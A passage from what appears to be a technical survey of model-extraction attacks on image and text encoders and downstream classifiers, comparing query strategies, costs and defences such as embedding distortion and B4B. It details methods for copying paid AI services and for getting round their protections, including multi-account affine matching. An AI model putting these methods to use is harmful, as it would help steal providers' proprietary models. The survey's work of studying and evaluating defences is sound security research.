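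Chen and colleagues found that accuracy tends to fall as the owner fine-tunes more of the network. The evidence became noticeably weaker for ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121. These three networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale features using running averages that fine-tuning updates. The results don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning more layers, because the researchers also cut the learning rate to a hundredth of its earlier value when they fine-tuned the last four or five blocks of layers.

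*Stealing the Invisible* (Shukla, Alam et al., 2024) describes an attack on fine-tuned victims. It uses adversarial examples, which are images altered to cause wrong answers. The same image often fools several networks but leads them to different wrong answers. The attacker fine-tunes ten copies of each of 27 public networks on data like the victim's and records how they classify the same altered images. The attacker then measures the victim's response time to narrow the list of candidate networks, and compares the victim's five highest class probabilities with the recorded results. On CIFAR-10, the attack identified the right network 88.8% of the time with fewer than 20 queries.

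This attacker needs fewer queries because he knows more and does more work in advance. He has data from the same source as the victim's training set and has fine-tuned 270 classifiers, any of which might already serve as a substitute for the victim. The 27 networks all have different architectures, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method can tell apart two encoders that differ only in their weights.

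An attacker who can partly observe the victim's hardware doesn't need crafted images. Al Rafi and colleagues found that individual functions on the graphics processor take different times to run in BERT-large models from different companies, even for the same input. Hugging Face's model ran 687 functions to answer a question, and NVIDIA's TensorFlow version ran 4,754. The pattern hardly changed when NVIDIA's model had been fine-tuned for another task. But these times depend on the software as well as the design, and an owner could presumably load one company's weights into another's code. An attacker who can read the processor's memory can compare the weights directly, as the attack in *GPUBreach* (2026) does for language models. He then already has the victim's weights, so he doesn't need to copy the model through queries.

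### A private encoder with a public base

A company could fine-tune a public encoder and sell embeddings from the result. Such a product could be competitive, since Arctic-Embed, the free BERT-based encoder, roughly matched OpenAI's and Cohere's. Arctic-Embed would be an example of this case if its makers had kept the weights private and sold the embeddings. Customers can't easily tell whether an existing service works this way, because providers such as Clarifai, OpenAI and Cohere disclose so little about their encoders.

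The experiments on stealing encoders don't measure how much a shared base would help an attacker. Liu and colleagues started their copies from random weights. Tamber and colleagues started from BERT, but nobody outside the two companies knows what the victim models started from. Some simple cases can still be worked out.

The easiest model to steal is a frozen public encoder with a private linear layer on top, so that the service returns Wf(x) + b. If f(x) has 768 numbers, each number in the answer is a weighted sum of 768 known values plus an offset. An attacker who knows f can solve for W and b from 769 suitable queries, without the logarithms needed for a classifier's probabilities. Many services scale their vectors to length 1, which hides the original length. The ratios between the returned numbers still give linear equations, so the attacker needs only a few more queries. The overall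 scale of W and b can't be recovered, but it doesn't affect the service's output.

If the owner trained an adapter inside the encoder, the equations are no longer linear, but counting the unknowns gives a rough idea of the difficulty. The adapter in Xie and colleagues' experiments on RoBERTa-large had 131,072 weights, which is as many numbers as 128 embeddings contain at 1,024 numbers each. A fully fine-tuned BERT-large has about 340 million weights, equivalent to about 332,000 embeddings. These counts don't show that an attack would work with that many embeddings, because some equations may be redundant and training may not find the solution. However, the attacker doesn't need to recover every weight to make a copy that behaves like the victim.

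In Xie and colleagues' attack, 32 examples were enough to copy the adapter's decisions on SST2 almost perfectly, but the attacker saw a vector for every token, directly from the adapted layers. An embedding service normally returns only one vector for the whole text, after all the layers have run.

Identifying the base encoder should also be easier than it is through a classifier, because the attacker can measure the distance between the victim's embeddings of a matched pair of images instead of seeing only whether their labels match. He can then compare that distance with the distance between unrelated images. Closely related encoders may still be hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues tested their attack on classifiers built either on clean encoders or on versions fine-tuned to contain a hidden backdoor. When the list of candidates included both versions, the attack identified the right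 one for 15 of 27 classifiers with clean encoders and 19 of 27 with backdoored ones. Confusing the two versions matters less to an attacker who only wants a starting point, because either version's weights would be close to the victim's.

The missing experiment would be to fine-tune a public encoder and then steal the resulting model three times, starting the copy from the same encoder, from a different encoder of similar quality, and from random weights. The untouched public encoder would be the no-query baseline. If it already does most of what a customer wants, as it may, even a perfect copy would give the attacker little extra.

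## Knowing the data, choosing the queries and reading the answers

A downstream model depends on two training sets. The encoder's maker used a broad one, such as a million photographs of everyday things, and the model's owner used a narrow one, such as 39,209 photographs of traffic signs. An attacker may have neither set and may not know which classes the service can return (in this example, the 43 types of sign).

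Oliynyk and colleagues sort attacks on classifiers by where the queries come from. The queries may come from the same source as the victim's training data, show the same kind of thing but come from elsewhere, be unrelated to the task, or be artificial. This works for a classifier trained from scratch, but a model built on an encoder has both pre-training and fine-tuning data, and the categories don't specify which of the two to compare the queries with. For a traffic-sign classifier, for example, ImageNet photographs have little to do with the task but may closely resemble the encoder's training images.

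The pre-training data is the easiest thing for an attacker to do without. Liu and colleagues copied encoders about as well with ImageNet as with the victim's own images. If the encoder is public, the attacker doesn't need the data at all, because he has the weights.

If the service returns a probability for every class, the attacker gets the whole list of classes from the first answer. If it returns only the predicted label, he doesn't learn that a class exists until one of his queries gets that label, and his copy can't learn to predict it before then. If the 43 signs came up equally often, he would need about 187 queries on average to see them all. A label that comes up once in a thousand queries takes a thousand queries on average to appear. Class names also help the attacker choose queries. Wang and colleagues' attacker could generate pictures of the right birds only because he knew the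 species.

### Broad queries and narrow boundaries

Task data is harder to replace, because a classifier's answers to unrelated inputs may not show where one class ends and the next begins. Suppose the traffic-sign head distinguishes 30 km/h signs from 50 km/h signs by a single feature t, answering "30" below 0.62 and "50" above it. Real speed-limit signs have values of t between 0.5 and 0.7, while photographs of dogs and kitchens fall below 0.2 or above 0.9. An attacker who sends only dogs and kitchens can learn that the boundary lies between 0.2 and 0.9, but cannot narrow that range by sending more of them. A copy with its boundary at 0.55 would match every answer he received but misclassify many real signs. Querying just two photographs of signs, at 0.60 and 0.64, would locate the boundary to within 0.04.

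Other kinds of answer make the dog photographs more useful. If the service returned exact probabilities and the attacker could compute t himself, any two photographs with different values of t would be enough, because the log-ratio of the probabilities is a linear function of t. An embedding service would return t for every photograph, along with 511 other features. An attacker stealing an encoder doesn't need to find boundaries, so a varied set of ordinary pictures works well.

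Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *MeaeQ*, encountered the boundary problem with text. When they sent randomly chosen Wikipedia sentences to a hate-speech detector, it returned one label up to 30 times as often as the other. At that ratio, 191 queries produce about six examples of the rarer label. Copies trained on 191 random sentences agreed with the victim on 45.2% of test texts, with practically no variation over ten runs, which suggests that they had learned to give every text the same label. Random Wikipedia sentences worked much better against a news classifier, where 360 of them gave 75.9% agreement. Dai and colleagues point out that many Wikipedia articles read like news, so the random sentences happened to include text similar to the news stories the victim classifies.

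*Attackers Can Do Better* holds the number of queries fixed and changes only the data. The victim is a CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights, and the attacker trains a ResNet-18 on its hard labels. CINIC-10 is another collection of photographs with the same ten classes, and the generated pictures come from Stable Diffusion. The table below shows how often the two models agree on CIFAR-10 test images.

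| Queries | CIFAR-10 images (%) | CINIC-10 images (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 82.7 | 73.4 | 67.1 |
| 10,000 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 70.6 |
| 45,000 | 95.4 | 91.8 | 74.0 |

A thousand images from the victim's own source helped the attacker more than 45,000 generated ones. He would also have overestimated the copy made with the 45,000 generated images. It agreed with the victim on 97.5% of held-out generated images, but on only 74.0% of real CIFAR-10 images. With CINIC-10 he would have underestimated his copy, expecting 83.5% agreement and getting 91.8%. So an attacker without task data also can't reliably tell how good his copy is.

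### What one answer can carry

A hard label with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits. A soft label has k numbers that add up to 1, so only k − 1 of them can vary independently. The table applies this to the traffic-sign company, assuming its services return 32 bits for each number.

| Answer | Free numbers | Most it can carry (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label, 43 classes | one choice | 5.4 |
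| Soft label, 43 classes | 42 | 1,344 |
| Embedding | 512 | 16,384 |

These are upper limits, and real answers may carry much less information. A label reaches its limit only if every class is equally likely. When one of two labels comes back 30 times as often as the other, each answer carries 0.21 bits on average instead of 1. The 191 answers from the hate-speech detector would then carry about 39 bits in total instead of 191. Choosing inputs that bring back a balanced mix of labels therefore yields more information from the same number of queries.

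How much an output helps the attacker also depends on what he already knows and what he wants. If he can run the company's public encoder himself, he learns nothing new from the 16,384 bits of an embedding it produces, but he still learns something about the secret head from a 5.4-bit label. Much of an embedding from a private encoder may also be irrelevant to his goal. For example, the linear traffic-sign head ignores at least 469 of the embedding's directions.

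More detailed answers do help when everything else is equal. Every study reviewed in *Attackers Can Do Better* that compared hard labels with probabilities got better copies from probabilities, but the gap varied a great deal. In two attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that used 10,000 unrelated images, agreement was 77.3% with probabilities and 64.2% with labels in one, and 77.8% and 75.4% in the other. With BERT, Krishna and colleagues found that hiding the probabilities made the copies less than a point worse.

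Attacks that get more information from each query don't always produce better copies, because they often differ in other ways. Some services return an explanation with each label, such as a heat map of the parts of the image that mattered most. One attack in the same review received labels and explanations for 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, and its copy agreed with the victim 72.5% of the time. The review's own attack reached 89.2% agreement with 5,000 queries and no explanations. Its copy started from ImageNet weights, which may have helped more than explanations would have.

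Finally, the attacker needs a training method that can use the target model's outputs. Cont-Steal, an attack based on this idea, receives the same embeddings as a plain matching attack but trains better copies from them.

### Cont-Steal

The plain attack in *Can't Steal?* minimizes the squared error between the copy's embedding and the victim's, one image at a time. Cont-Steal also uses the relations between images. For every image i in a batch, the attacker makes two randomly altered versions, sends one to the victim and passes the other through the copy. Let vᵢ be the victim's embedding, aᵢ the copy's embedding, and c the cosine similarity between two vectors. The loss for image i is

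−log [ exp(c(aᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / ( Σₖ exp(c(aᵢ, vₖ)/τ) + Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(c(aᵢ, aₖ)/τ) ) ]

where k runs over the batch, normally 128 images, and τ is a constant. To lower the loss, the copy has to bring aᵢ close to vᵢ and keep it away from two groups of vectors, the victim's embeddings of the other images and its own embeddings of them. Without the sum over the copy's own embeddings, this would be the InfoNCE loss that Dziedzic and colleagues used.

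The victims were ResNet-18 encoders, pre-trained with one of four contrastive methods on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table compares ways of training a copy of a CIFAR-10 encoder from its embeddings. To measure agreement, the researchers trained one linear head for CIFAR-10 on the victim and another on the copy, then counted how often the two classifiers predicted the same class.

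| Training method | Agreement with CIFAR-10 queries (%) | Agreement with STL10 queries (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 21.3 | 17.8 |
| Squared error | 78.5 | 49.9 |
| StolenEncoder | 81.1 | 76.6 |
| InfoNCE | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Cont-Steal | 84.5 | 82.9 |

KL divergence compares two lists of probabilities, and an embedding isn't a list of probabilities, so it's no surprise that KL divergence failed here. Its failure shows that an attacker can get a worse copy from 512 numbers per query than from a single label. When the attacker switched from the victim's own images to STL10, the attack using squared error lost almost 29 points, while Cont-Steal lost less than two.

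It is less certain how much of this gain comes from the extra sum over the copy's own embeddings. According to the paper's text, removing that sum from an attack on another encoder lowered agreement from 81.7% to 31.4%, but the table of results lists the sum over the victim's embeddings as the one removed. InfoNCE has no sum over the copy's own embeddings and came within about two points of Cont-Steal. This suggests that the extra sum adds a little and that most of the gain comes from comparing each image with the others.

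The copy's architecture mattered little, as in StolenEncoder. Against a ResNet-18 pre-trained with SimCLR, a ResNet-50 copy reached 84.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 copy 83.9% and a MobileNetV2 copy 81.1%.

The paper concludes that Cont-Steal depends little on the query data, but its appendix shows a limit. It reports attacks on public encoders, including CLIP, that were trained on much more data than CIFAR-10 contains. Copies of CLIP agreed with it on 88.9% of CIFAR-10 test images when the queries came from CIFAR-10, 90.5% with STL10 and 89.3% with house numbers, but only 59.8% with Fashion-MNIST. The house-number images also cover a narrow subject, but they are colour photographs with varied backgrounds. Fashion-MNIST's small grey pictures of clothes presumably leave much of what CLIP computes unused.

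The same appendix includes two transformer encoders, ViT and MAE, so such encoders aren't quite as unexplored as Wu and colleagues suggest. The ViT result is hard to interpret, though, because the appendix doesn't give the copy's starting weights. A copy made with house-number queries agreed with the victim on 94.4% of CIFAR-10 images, although the victim labelled only 89.6% correctly. The copy must have repeated many of the victim's mistakes on pictures unlike its queries, which would be remarkable unless it had started from the same public weights as the victim.

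### What Cont-Steal costs

*Can't Steal?* estimates that copying the SimCLR encoder takes 37 minutes and $11.83, compared with 20 hours and $58.68 for training it from scratch. Of the $11.83, $10 is for queries at $1 per thousand, enough for 10,000 queries.

This doesn't fit the published algorithm, in which the attacker sends the victim a newly altered version of every image in every epoch. With 10,000 images and 100 epochs, that would take a million queries and cost $1,000, about 17 times as much as training the encoder honestly. The attacker could buy one answer per image and reuse it, as StolenEncoder does, but the victim's answer in each pair would then stay the same throughout training, and the scores above may not hold.

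Cont-Steal beats the plain squared-error attack even with fewer images and shorter training. It reached 56.2% agreement with a tenth of the STL10 images and ten epochs, while the squared-error attack reached 47.9% with all the images and 100 epochs.

The researchers also used the copy to make adversarial examples against the victim, and compared it with a baseline that needed no queries. Examples made with the copy lowered the victim's accuracy to between 13.1% and 20.3%, depending on the method. Examples made with an unrelated ResNet-18, trained only on house numbers, lowered it to between 19.4% and 24.6%. Using the stolen copy therefore lowered accuracy by a further 4 to 6 points. A baseline trained on the attacker's own STL10 images would probably have narrowed this gap, since the victim's task in this test was to classify STL10.

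### Is an encoder easier to steal than the classifier on top of it?

*Can't Steal?* reports that the encoder was easier to steal than the classifier in every case tested. When the attacker queried with CIFAR-10 images, the copy of the encoder reached 78.5% agreement and the copy of the classifier, made from its hard labels, reached 71.2%. With images of house numbers, the figures were 50.7% and 19.2%. Both attacks were the plain version, without Cont-Steal's better loss.

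But the two copies weren't trained on the same information. A stolen encoder can't classify anything without a head, and the researchers trained one on labelled data from the downstream task. In the paper's description, the classifier thief gets only the service's probabilities or labels for their own query images. In the house-number test, the classifier copy has to learn to recognise cats, lorries and ships from a CIFAR-10 classifier's outputs on photographs of digits. The encoder copy was also trained using the digits, but its head then learned from correctly labelled pictures of cats, lorries and ships.

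A labelled training set helps a lot even when the encoder is useless. A linear classifier on raw pixels gets roughly 40% of CIFAR-10 test images right. The stolen encoder's 50.7% agreement therefore looks much less impressive, and the gap of more than 31 points is weak evidence about the answers the two attackers received.

The comparison would have been fair if the researchers had discarded the stolen classifier's last layer and trained a new head on the same labelled data. Dziedzic and colleagues did this with their own victim model, and the stolen encoder still scored higher, 75.5% to 66.9% on CIFAR-10. Embeddings therefore do seem more useful than predictions for training a copy, even for the classifier's own task, but an advantage of about 9 points is more believable than one of 31.

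What an attacker should steal also depends on how much labelled data he has. With plenty of labelled traffic signs, he would do better to steal an encoder and train a classification head on it. If he has no labels, copying an embedding service won't give him a sign classifier, however good the copy, but a prediction service will label his photographs for him.

### Finding good queries in a broad source

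An attacker without task data can search a broad text collection for passages that resemble it. Dai and colleagues did this with WikiText-103, a large body of Wikipedia text. Their attacker knows what the service does, but gets only hard labels from it and can get only a few hundred of them. The attack has two steps before the first query.

The attacker first filters Wikipedia sentences for relevance. He describes the task in a short sentence, such as "This is a movie review." He then uses a public language model, trained on MNLI to predict whether one sentence implies another, to estimate the probability that each Wikipedia sentence implies the description. He keeps the sentences with a probability of at least 0.95.

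Next the attacker removes near-duplicate sentences. He computes an embedding for every remaining sentence, groups the embeddings into clusters, one for each query he can make, and picks the sentence closest to the centre of each cluster. He sends these sentences to the victim model and fine-tunes a public BERT on the answers.

The victims were BERT-base classifiers for hate speech, film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and news topics (AG News). The table gives average agreement over ten runs for MeaeQ and three other ways of choosing Wikipedia sentences. "Random, in rounds" spreads randomly chosen queries over several rounds. "Least certain" also works in rounds, each time picking the sentences the current copy is least sure about.

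| Victim and queries | Random (%) | Random, in rounds (%) | Least certain (%) | MeaeQ (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech, 191 | 45.2 | 44.3 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech, 574 | 47.7 | 51.0 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| SST-2, 201 | 67.8 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| SST-2, 536 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| IMDB, 120 | 53.4 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| IMDB, 320 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| AG News, 360 | 75.9 | 81.1 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
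| AG News, 960 | 82.3 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

MeaeQ did best on every task, and its lead was largest on the tasks that random sentences resembled least. On news, it beat the next best method by about a point. This is weak evidence that it is better there, because the two random methods differ by up to 5 points on news even though neither selects its queries.

The filter mattered most. Dai and colleagues found that leaving it out weakened the attack at every query budget, while leaving out the clustering mattered less as the budget grew. Clustering chooses among the sentences that pass the filter, so an attacker with enough queries to send them all doesn't need it.

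Filtering still only partly replaces task data. On IMDB, Dai and colleagues also drew queries at random from the victim's own training reviews, which gave 75.5% agreement with 120 queries and 84.7% with 320. MeaeQ closed 54% of the gap between random Wikipedia sentences and these reviews with 120 queries, and 78% with 320. Random sentences from SST-2, taken from other film reviews, did better than MeaeQ with 120 queries and worse with 320.

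A no-query baseline is missing here and would be especially easy to add. The attacker can use the filtering model to test whether a text implies "This is a hate speech", so he has a crude hate-speech detector before he sends any queries. For film reviews, he could use the same model to test whether a text implies that the film was good. The victim's answers are worth paying for only to the extent that the copy outperforms these classifiers, which need no queries.

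Dai and colleagues also attacked a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which they had instructed to label sentences as "Hate" or "Nohate". With about 1,500 queries, MeaeQ trained a RoBERTa-large copy that agreed with ChatGPT on 85.4% of test texts, compared with 76.6% for the least-certain method and 59.8% for random sentences. These figures are the best of ten attempts, so an attacker with one attempt should expect lower agreement. The copy had 355 million weights and reproduced only one of ChatGPT's skills, detecting hate speech.

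### Choosing queries while the attack is running

MeaeQ chooses its queries before the victim has answered any. The least-certain method relies on the copy to identify useful queries, which a copy trained on only a few dozen answers does poorly. *Attackers Can Do Better* found the same pattern with generated images in 2025. The attack used the copy's predictions to choose from 45,000 images. Compared with choosing at random, agreement changed as follows:

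| Queries | Small victim trained from scratch | ResNet-34 trained from scratch | ResNet-34 with ImageNet weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +1.1 |
| 5,000 | −0.2 | +3.1 | −2.2 |
| 10,000 | +3.3 | +5.2 | +5.0 |
| 20,000 | +1.2 | +2.6 | +4.5 |

Selection became reliable at 10,000 queries. For both ResNet-34 victims, 10,000 selected pictures gave slightly higher agreement than all 45,000, but the results are too noisy to be sure that selection reduces the number of queries needed by that much. For example, 20,000 randomly chosen pictures gave a copy of the pre-trained victim that was 3 points worse than the copy from 5,000.

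A careful attacker would combine the two approaches, using the task description to choose the first queries and the copy to choose later ones. Wang and colleagues' attack on adapters does nearly this, with mixed results.

Some attacks on generative language models, such as Model Leeching and QEDKS in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, involve writing queries instead of choosing them. With these models, the attacker can ask about whatever the last answer left unclear, which has no obvious equivalent when each answer is one of two labels.

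### The assumptions side by side

The table lists what the main studies assume. Prices marked with a dagger are calculated from the number of queries at $1 per thousand, the rate *Can't Steal?* took from Amazon. The other prices are what the researchers paid or estimated.

| Study | Secret | Query data | Knowledge of the victim's network | Answers | Queries | Price of queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
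| Liu and colleagues | Image encoder | ImageNet or STL10 photographs | None needed | Embeddings | 2,500 to 113,000 | $16 for 5,000 |
| *Can't Steal?* | Image encoder | CIFAR-10 or three other image sets | Architecture, in most tests | Embeddings | 10,000 by its own cost estimate | $10 |
| Tamber and colleagues | Text encoder | Web-search questions and passages | None | Embeddings | 100,000 to 8.7 million | $88 for OpenAI's embeddings |
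| Krishna and colleagues | Head and fine-tuned weights | Wikipedia text or random words | Base encoder, in most tests | Mostly probabilities | 9,427 to 471,350 | $5 to $516 |
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, frozen victims | Head | Real sentences from the task | Exact encoder | Log-probabilities | 513 to 1,536 | $0.51 to $1.54† |
| Raj and Varma | Head, sometimes fine-tuned weights | ImageNet photographs | None needed | Hard labels | 5,000 | $5† |
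| Wang and colleagues | Adapter and head | Pictures generated from class names | Base encoder, in some tests | Mostly soft labels | 10,000 | $10† |
| Dai and colleagues | Head and fine-tuned weights | Wikipedia sentences on the task's topic | Base encoder, in most tests | Hard labels | 120 to 960 | $0.12 to $0.96† |
| *Attackers Can Do Better* | Whole classifier | CIFAR-10, related or generated images | Architecture, in some tests | Hard labels | 1,000 to 45,000 | $1 to $45† |

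The query counts in the table can't be used to rank the attacks by efficiency, because the attacks copy different things and start with different amounts of the victim model. MeaeQ, which has the lowest count, makes a copy that does one task with two or four classes and starts from the victim's own base encoder. Tamber and colleagues' copy, which took the most queries, has to place any passage of text close to where OpenAI's encoder would place it. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues needed only 513 queries because everything except a small linear layer was public and unchanged.

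The query counts don't all measure the same thing. Some are the most queries a study tried. Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish this from the number an attack needs, since the copy may stop improving much earlier. For example, Krishna and colleagues' copy of a film-review model was nearly as good with a tenth of the queries. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend counting any queries used to label test data for the copy, which not every study does.

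They suggest dividing the number of queries by the size of the victim's training set, as a rough correction for how hard the task is. By that measure, two of MeaeQ's smallest attacks differ widely. The 191 queries against the hate-speech detector are 10% of its 1,914 training texts, while the 201 queries against the SST-2 classifier are 0.3% of its 67,349. The ratio is useful for comparing classifiers trained from scratch, but it works less well for models built on encoders, because most of what the victim learned came from pre-training data that the ratio leaves out.

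Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Among the attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers that *Attackers Can Do Better* lists, one used artificial images and hard labels and reached 78.7% accuracy with 20 million queries. The paper's own attack reached 78.5% with 45,000, partly because Stable Diffusion could already generate images of cats and ships, and because the copy began with ImageNet weights. Both attacks count as data-free, although the second relies on models trained on a great many real images. An attacker can also shift queries from the victim to other services. Fu and colleagues' method of identifying a base encoder sends the victim only 310 queries, but first sends about a million to each candidate.

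Prices don't settle the matter either, since the same 10,000 queries cost $32 at Clarifai's 2022 rate and $10 at Amazon's.

Oliynyk and colleagues argue that attacks are comparable only if they assume the same knowledge. By that standard, few can be compared. Their scheme classifies attacks by four kinds of data, three kinds of answer, and whether the copy has the same architecture as the victim, which gives 24 combinations. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers, no more than 11 fall under any one combination, and a quarter of the combinations have none. The scheme leaves out the copy's starting weights because too few papers report them. Distinguishing copies that start from the victim's base encoder, another public encoder or random weights would raise the number of combinations to 72.

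*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* reruns existing attacks. It gives six of them the same number of queries, and those that use a fixed pool get the same prompts from it. It also varies the query budget for four of the attacks, which can show whether an attack that does best with few queries still does best with many. Nobody has yet done the same for attacks on encoders and the classifiers built on them.

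## Which defences fit which attack

A defence that weakens a service's answers hurts honest customers as well as thieves, and how much it hurts them depends on what they are buying. The traffic-sign company can return only the name of the sign, without probabilities. Most customers lose little, although some use the probabilities to pick out doubtful cases for a human inspector. An embedding service can't reduce its output in this way, because its customers train heads for tasks the provider doesn't know about. Its vectors have to stay useful for all those tasks, which also makes them useful to someone stealing the encoder.

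Returning only labels protects a prediction service against some attacks more than others. An attacker who is solving for the head on a frozen public encoder can no longer set up equations from the probabilities, so he needs roughly ten times as many queries. Hiding the probabilities may barely affect an attacker who fine-tunes a copy, and Krishna and colleagues concluded from their BERT experiments that it isn't a viable defence.

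### Distorted embeddings

Liu and colleagues tested three ways of weakening an embedding. The first keeps only the k features with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. The second rounds every feature to a few decimal places. The third, poisoning, adds a perturbation of length at most ε to each embedding to raise the loss in the thief's training. The provider trains a stand-in for the thief's copy and finds the perturbation that most increases the stand-in's loss.

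In these tests, the honest customer trains and tests a traffic-sign head on the distorted vectors, and the thief trains his copy on them. The table gives the percentage accuracy each reaches for two of the three victims.

| Defence | STL10 victim: customer | STL10 victim: thief | CIFAR-10 victim: customer | CIFAR-10 victim: thief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.97 | 74.57 | 80.67 | 79.43 |
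| Largest 100 of 512 features | 72.85 | 74.87 | 78.07 | 78.66 |
| Largest 30 features | 60.99 | 69.77 | 68.24 | 69.49 |
| Largest 10 features | 48.67 | 63.44 | 56.59 | 61.39 |
| Rounding to one decimal | 66.25 | 75.10 | 72.87 | 77.05 |
| Poisoning, ε = 3 | 73.59 | 73.70 | 82.43 | 71.12 |
| Poisoning, ε = 10 | 48.28 | 53.41 | 66.91 | 57.56 |

Keeping ten features on STL10 leaves the customer with 48.67% and the thief with 63.44%. Rounding to one decimal costs the customer about 8 points and the thief at most 2.4. (Liu and colleagues write that neither is sensitive to rounding, which is true only for two or three decimals.)

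Distorting the encoder's output vectors probably harms the customer more than the thief. The customer depends on the distorted vectors for every image, including each one the finished product receives, while the thief needs them only to train a copy. That copy then returns complete vectors, and some of the distortion will have averaged out over thousands of training images.

Truncation strong enough to make theft pointless also makes the service useless to customers. When the CIFAR-10 victim returns only 30 features, the thief's copy reaches 69.49% accuracy, below the 71.40% of an encoder trained without querying the service. Customers get only 68.24%, so they would also do better to train their own encoder.

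Poisoning did better in one case, the CIFAR-10 victim with ε = 3, where the customer gained 1.8 points while the thief lost 8.3 and ended up just below the no-query baseline. This result contradicts Liu and colleagues' own conclusion that poisoning hurts the thief only by hurting the service. On STL10, though, each side lost about a point at the same ε. The test also favours the provider, who knows exactly how the thief trains his copy.

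In a test by Dziedzic and colleagues, plain random noise gave a similar but smaller advantage, lowering a copy's accuracy by up to 10% and that of honest customers by 1% to 2% when the thief did nothing to counter it. They doubt that poisoning can be made practical for encoders, because the provider would have to guess which tasks and labels its customers have in mind. *BESA* found in 2025 that attackers can partly undo such perturbations and so train better copies.

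### Penalising broad use

If every customer gets the same distortion, the provider has to choose between protecting the encoder and selling useful embeddings. Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, avoid this choice by distorting each account's embeddings according to its queries. They reason that a customer with one task sends similar images, whose embeddings lie in a small region of the embedding space, while a thief who wants the whole encoder needs embeddings from all over that space.

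The service measures this with a hash function that puts nearby embeddings into the same bucket. There are 4,096 buckets, and an account's coverage c is the share of them that its embeddings have reached. The service then adds random noise to each answer, with standard deviation

σ = λ (exp(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1)

Dubiński and colleagues set λ = 10⁻⁶, α = 1 and β = 0.8, so the noise reaches 1 when an account has filled 80% of the buckets. The noise grows exponentially, so it is only about 0.0002 at 30% coverage and 0.03 at 60%.

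The defence was tested on a public ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet. After 50,000 queries, each ordinary task tested had filled less than 30% of the buckets. ImageNet photographs filled about 80% after 100,000 queries. The table gives the accuracy of heads trained on the service's embeddings or on a thief's copy.

| User and number of queries | CIFAR-10, no defence (%) | CIFAR-10, B4B (%) | Fashion-MNIST, no defence (%) | Fashion-MNIST, B4B (%) |
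| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest customer, whole dataset | 90.41 | 90.24 | 91.22 | 91.7 |
| Thief, 50,000 ImageNet photographs | 65.2 | 35.72 | 88.5 | 70.01 |
| Thief, 100,000 ImageNet photographs | 68.1 | 12.01 | 89.0 | 69.63 |

Both copies stolen under the defence are worthless on CIFAR-10, since a linear classifier on raw pixels would beat them. But an attacker who knew about the defence could stop training early or discard the later responses, which are mostly noise, so 12.01% isn't a fair estimate of the accuracy such an attacker would get.

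A thief with few queries may escape the penalty altogether. Liu and colleagues' main attacks used as few as 2,500, which can fill at most 2,500 buckets, or 61%. With these settings the noise would never exceed 0.04, and Dubiński and colleagues found that constant noise of 0.1 cost customers and thieves less than 1%. An encoder pre-trained on ImageNet takes more queries to copy than the small ones in Liu and colleagues' main tests, and a provider could make the noise rise sooner, but then it would also reach honest customers sooner. (The paper's evidence on what noise does is inconsistent. It reports that heads fall to random guessing at a σ of about 0.5, and elsewhere that a σ of 10 costs between 15% and a little over 40%.)

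The defence also assumes that honest customers have narrow tasks. In the experiment, they sorted pictures into ten classes. A customer sorting photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories would send the same pictures as the thief, and after 100,000 of them the embeddings he received would be useless. A photo-search company or a firm that resells the embeddings to its own clients would have the same problem.

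### More than one account

A thief can open several accounts and send each a narrow set of images. B4B counters this by applying a different secret transformation to each account's embeddings. The main test used a random affine transformation (a matrix multiplication plus an offset). A linear head can adapt to it, but embeddings from different accounts can no longer be directly combined.

The thief can send some of the same images through both accounts and use the paired outputs to fit a map from one set of vectors to the other. With 50,000 queries on each of two accounts, 10,000 of them overlapping, the stolen copy scored 39.56% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than with one account but far below a copy of the undefended encoder. Splitting 100,000 queries among six accounts gave 26.62%. Dubiński and colleagues write that with ten accounts, the overlap leaves no usable data.

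That last result follows from the choice of overlap. If the thief uses 10,000 queries on each account to match it to the others, ten accounts with 10,000 queries each have none left for new images. But the embeddings have 2,048 features, and 2,049 suitable pairs are enough to solve for an affine map when the answers are exact. They would be nearly exact here, because 2,049 queries fill at most half the buckets, and the noise at that level is below 0.006. With that overlap, the thief would get embeddings of about 81,600 different images from his ten accounts. He would probably want more pairs than the minimum, since small errors can grow when he solves the equations. Still, matching an extra account seems to take closer to a few thousand queries than to 10,000.

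Dubiński and colleagues also tried converting each embedding into a list of zeros and ones, which a linear map can't fully undo. The conversion lowered honest customers' accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.41% to 88.78%.

These tests all used linear heads. Many customers of text encoders search an archive by comparing vectors, and a general affine transformation changes the distances and angles between them. For those customers, the provider could only use a milder transformation that preserves both, such as shuffling the features.

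### Recognising a thief by his queries

Cont-Steal and RDA send the service several altered versions of each image, which leaves a pattern in the query log. Dziedzic and colleagues propose keeping a compressed record of each account's past queries and checking whether a new one closely matches an old one. They found that this identifies altered versions fairly well, especially if the provider compares the outputs of its projection head from pre-training. The check would not detect StolenEncoder, which sends each image only once. It would also flag an honest customer who trains a head on flipped and cropped photographs, which is common practice.

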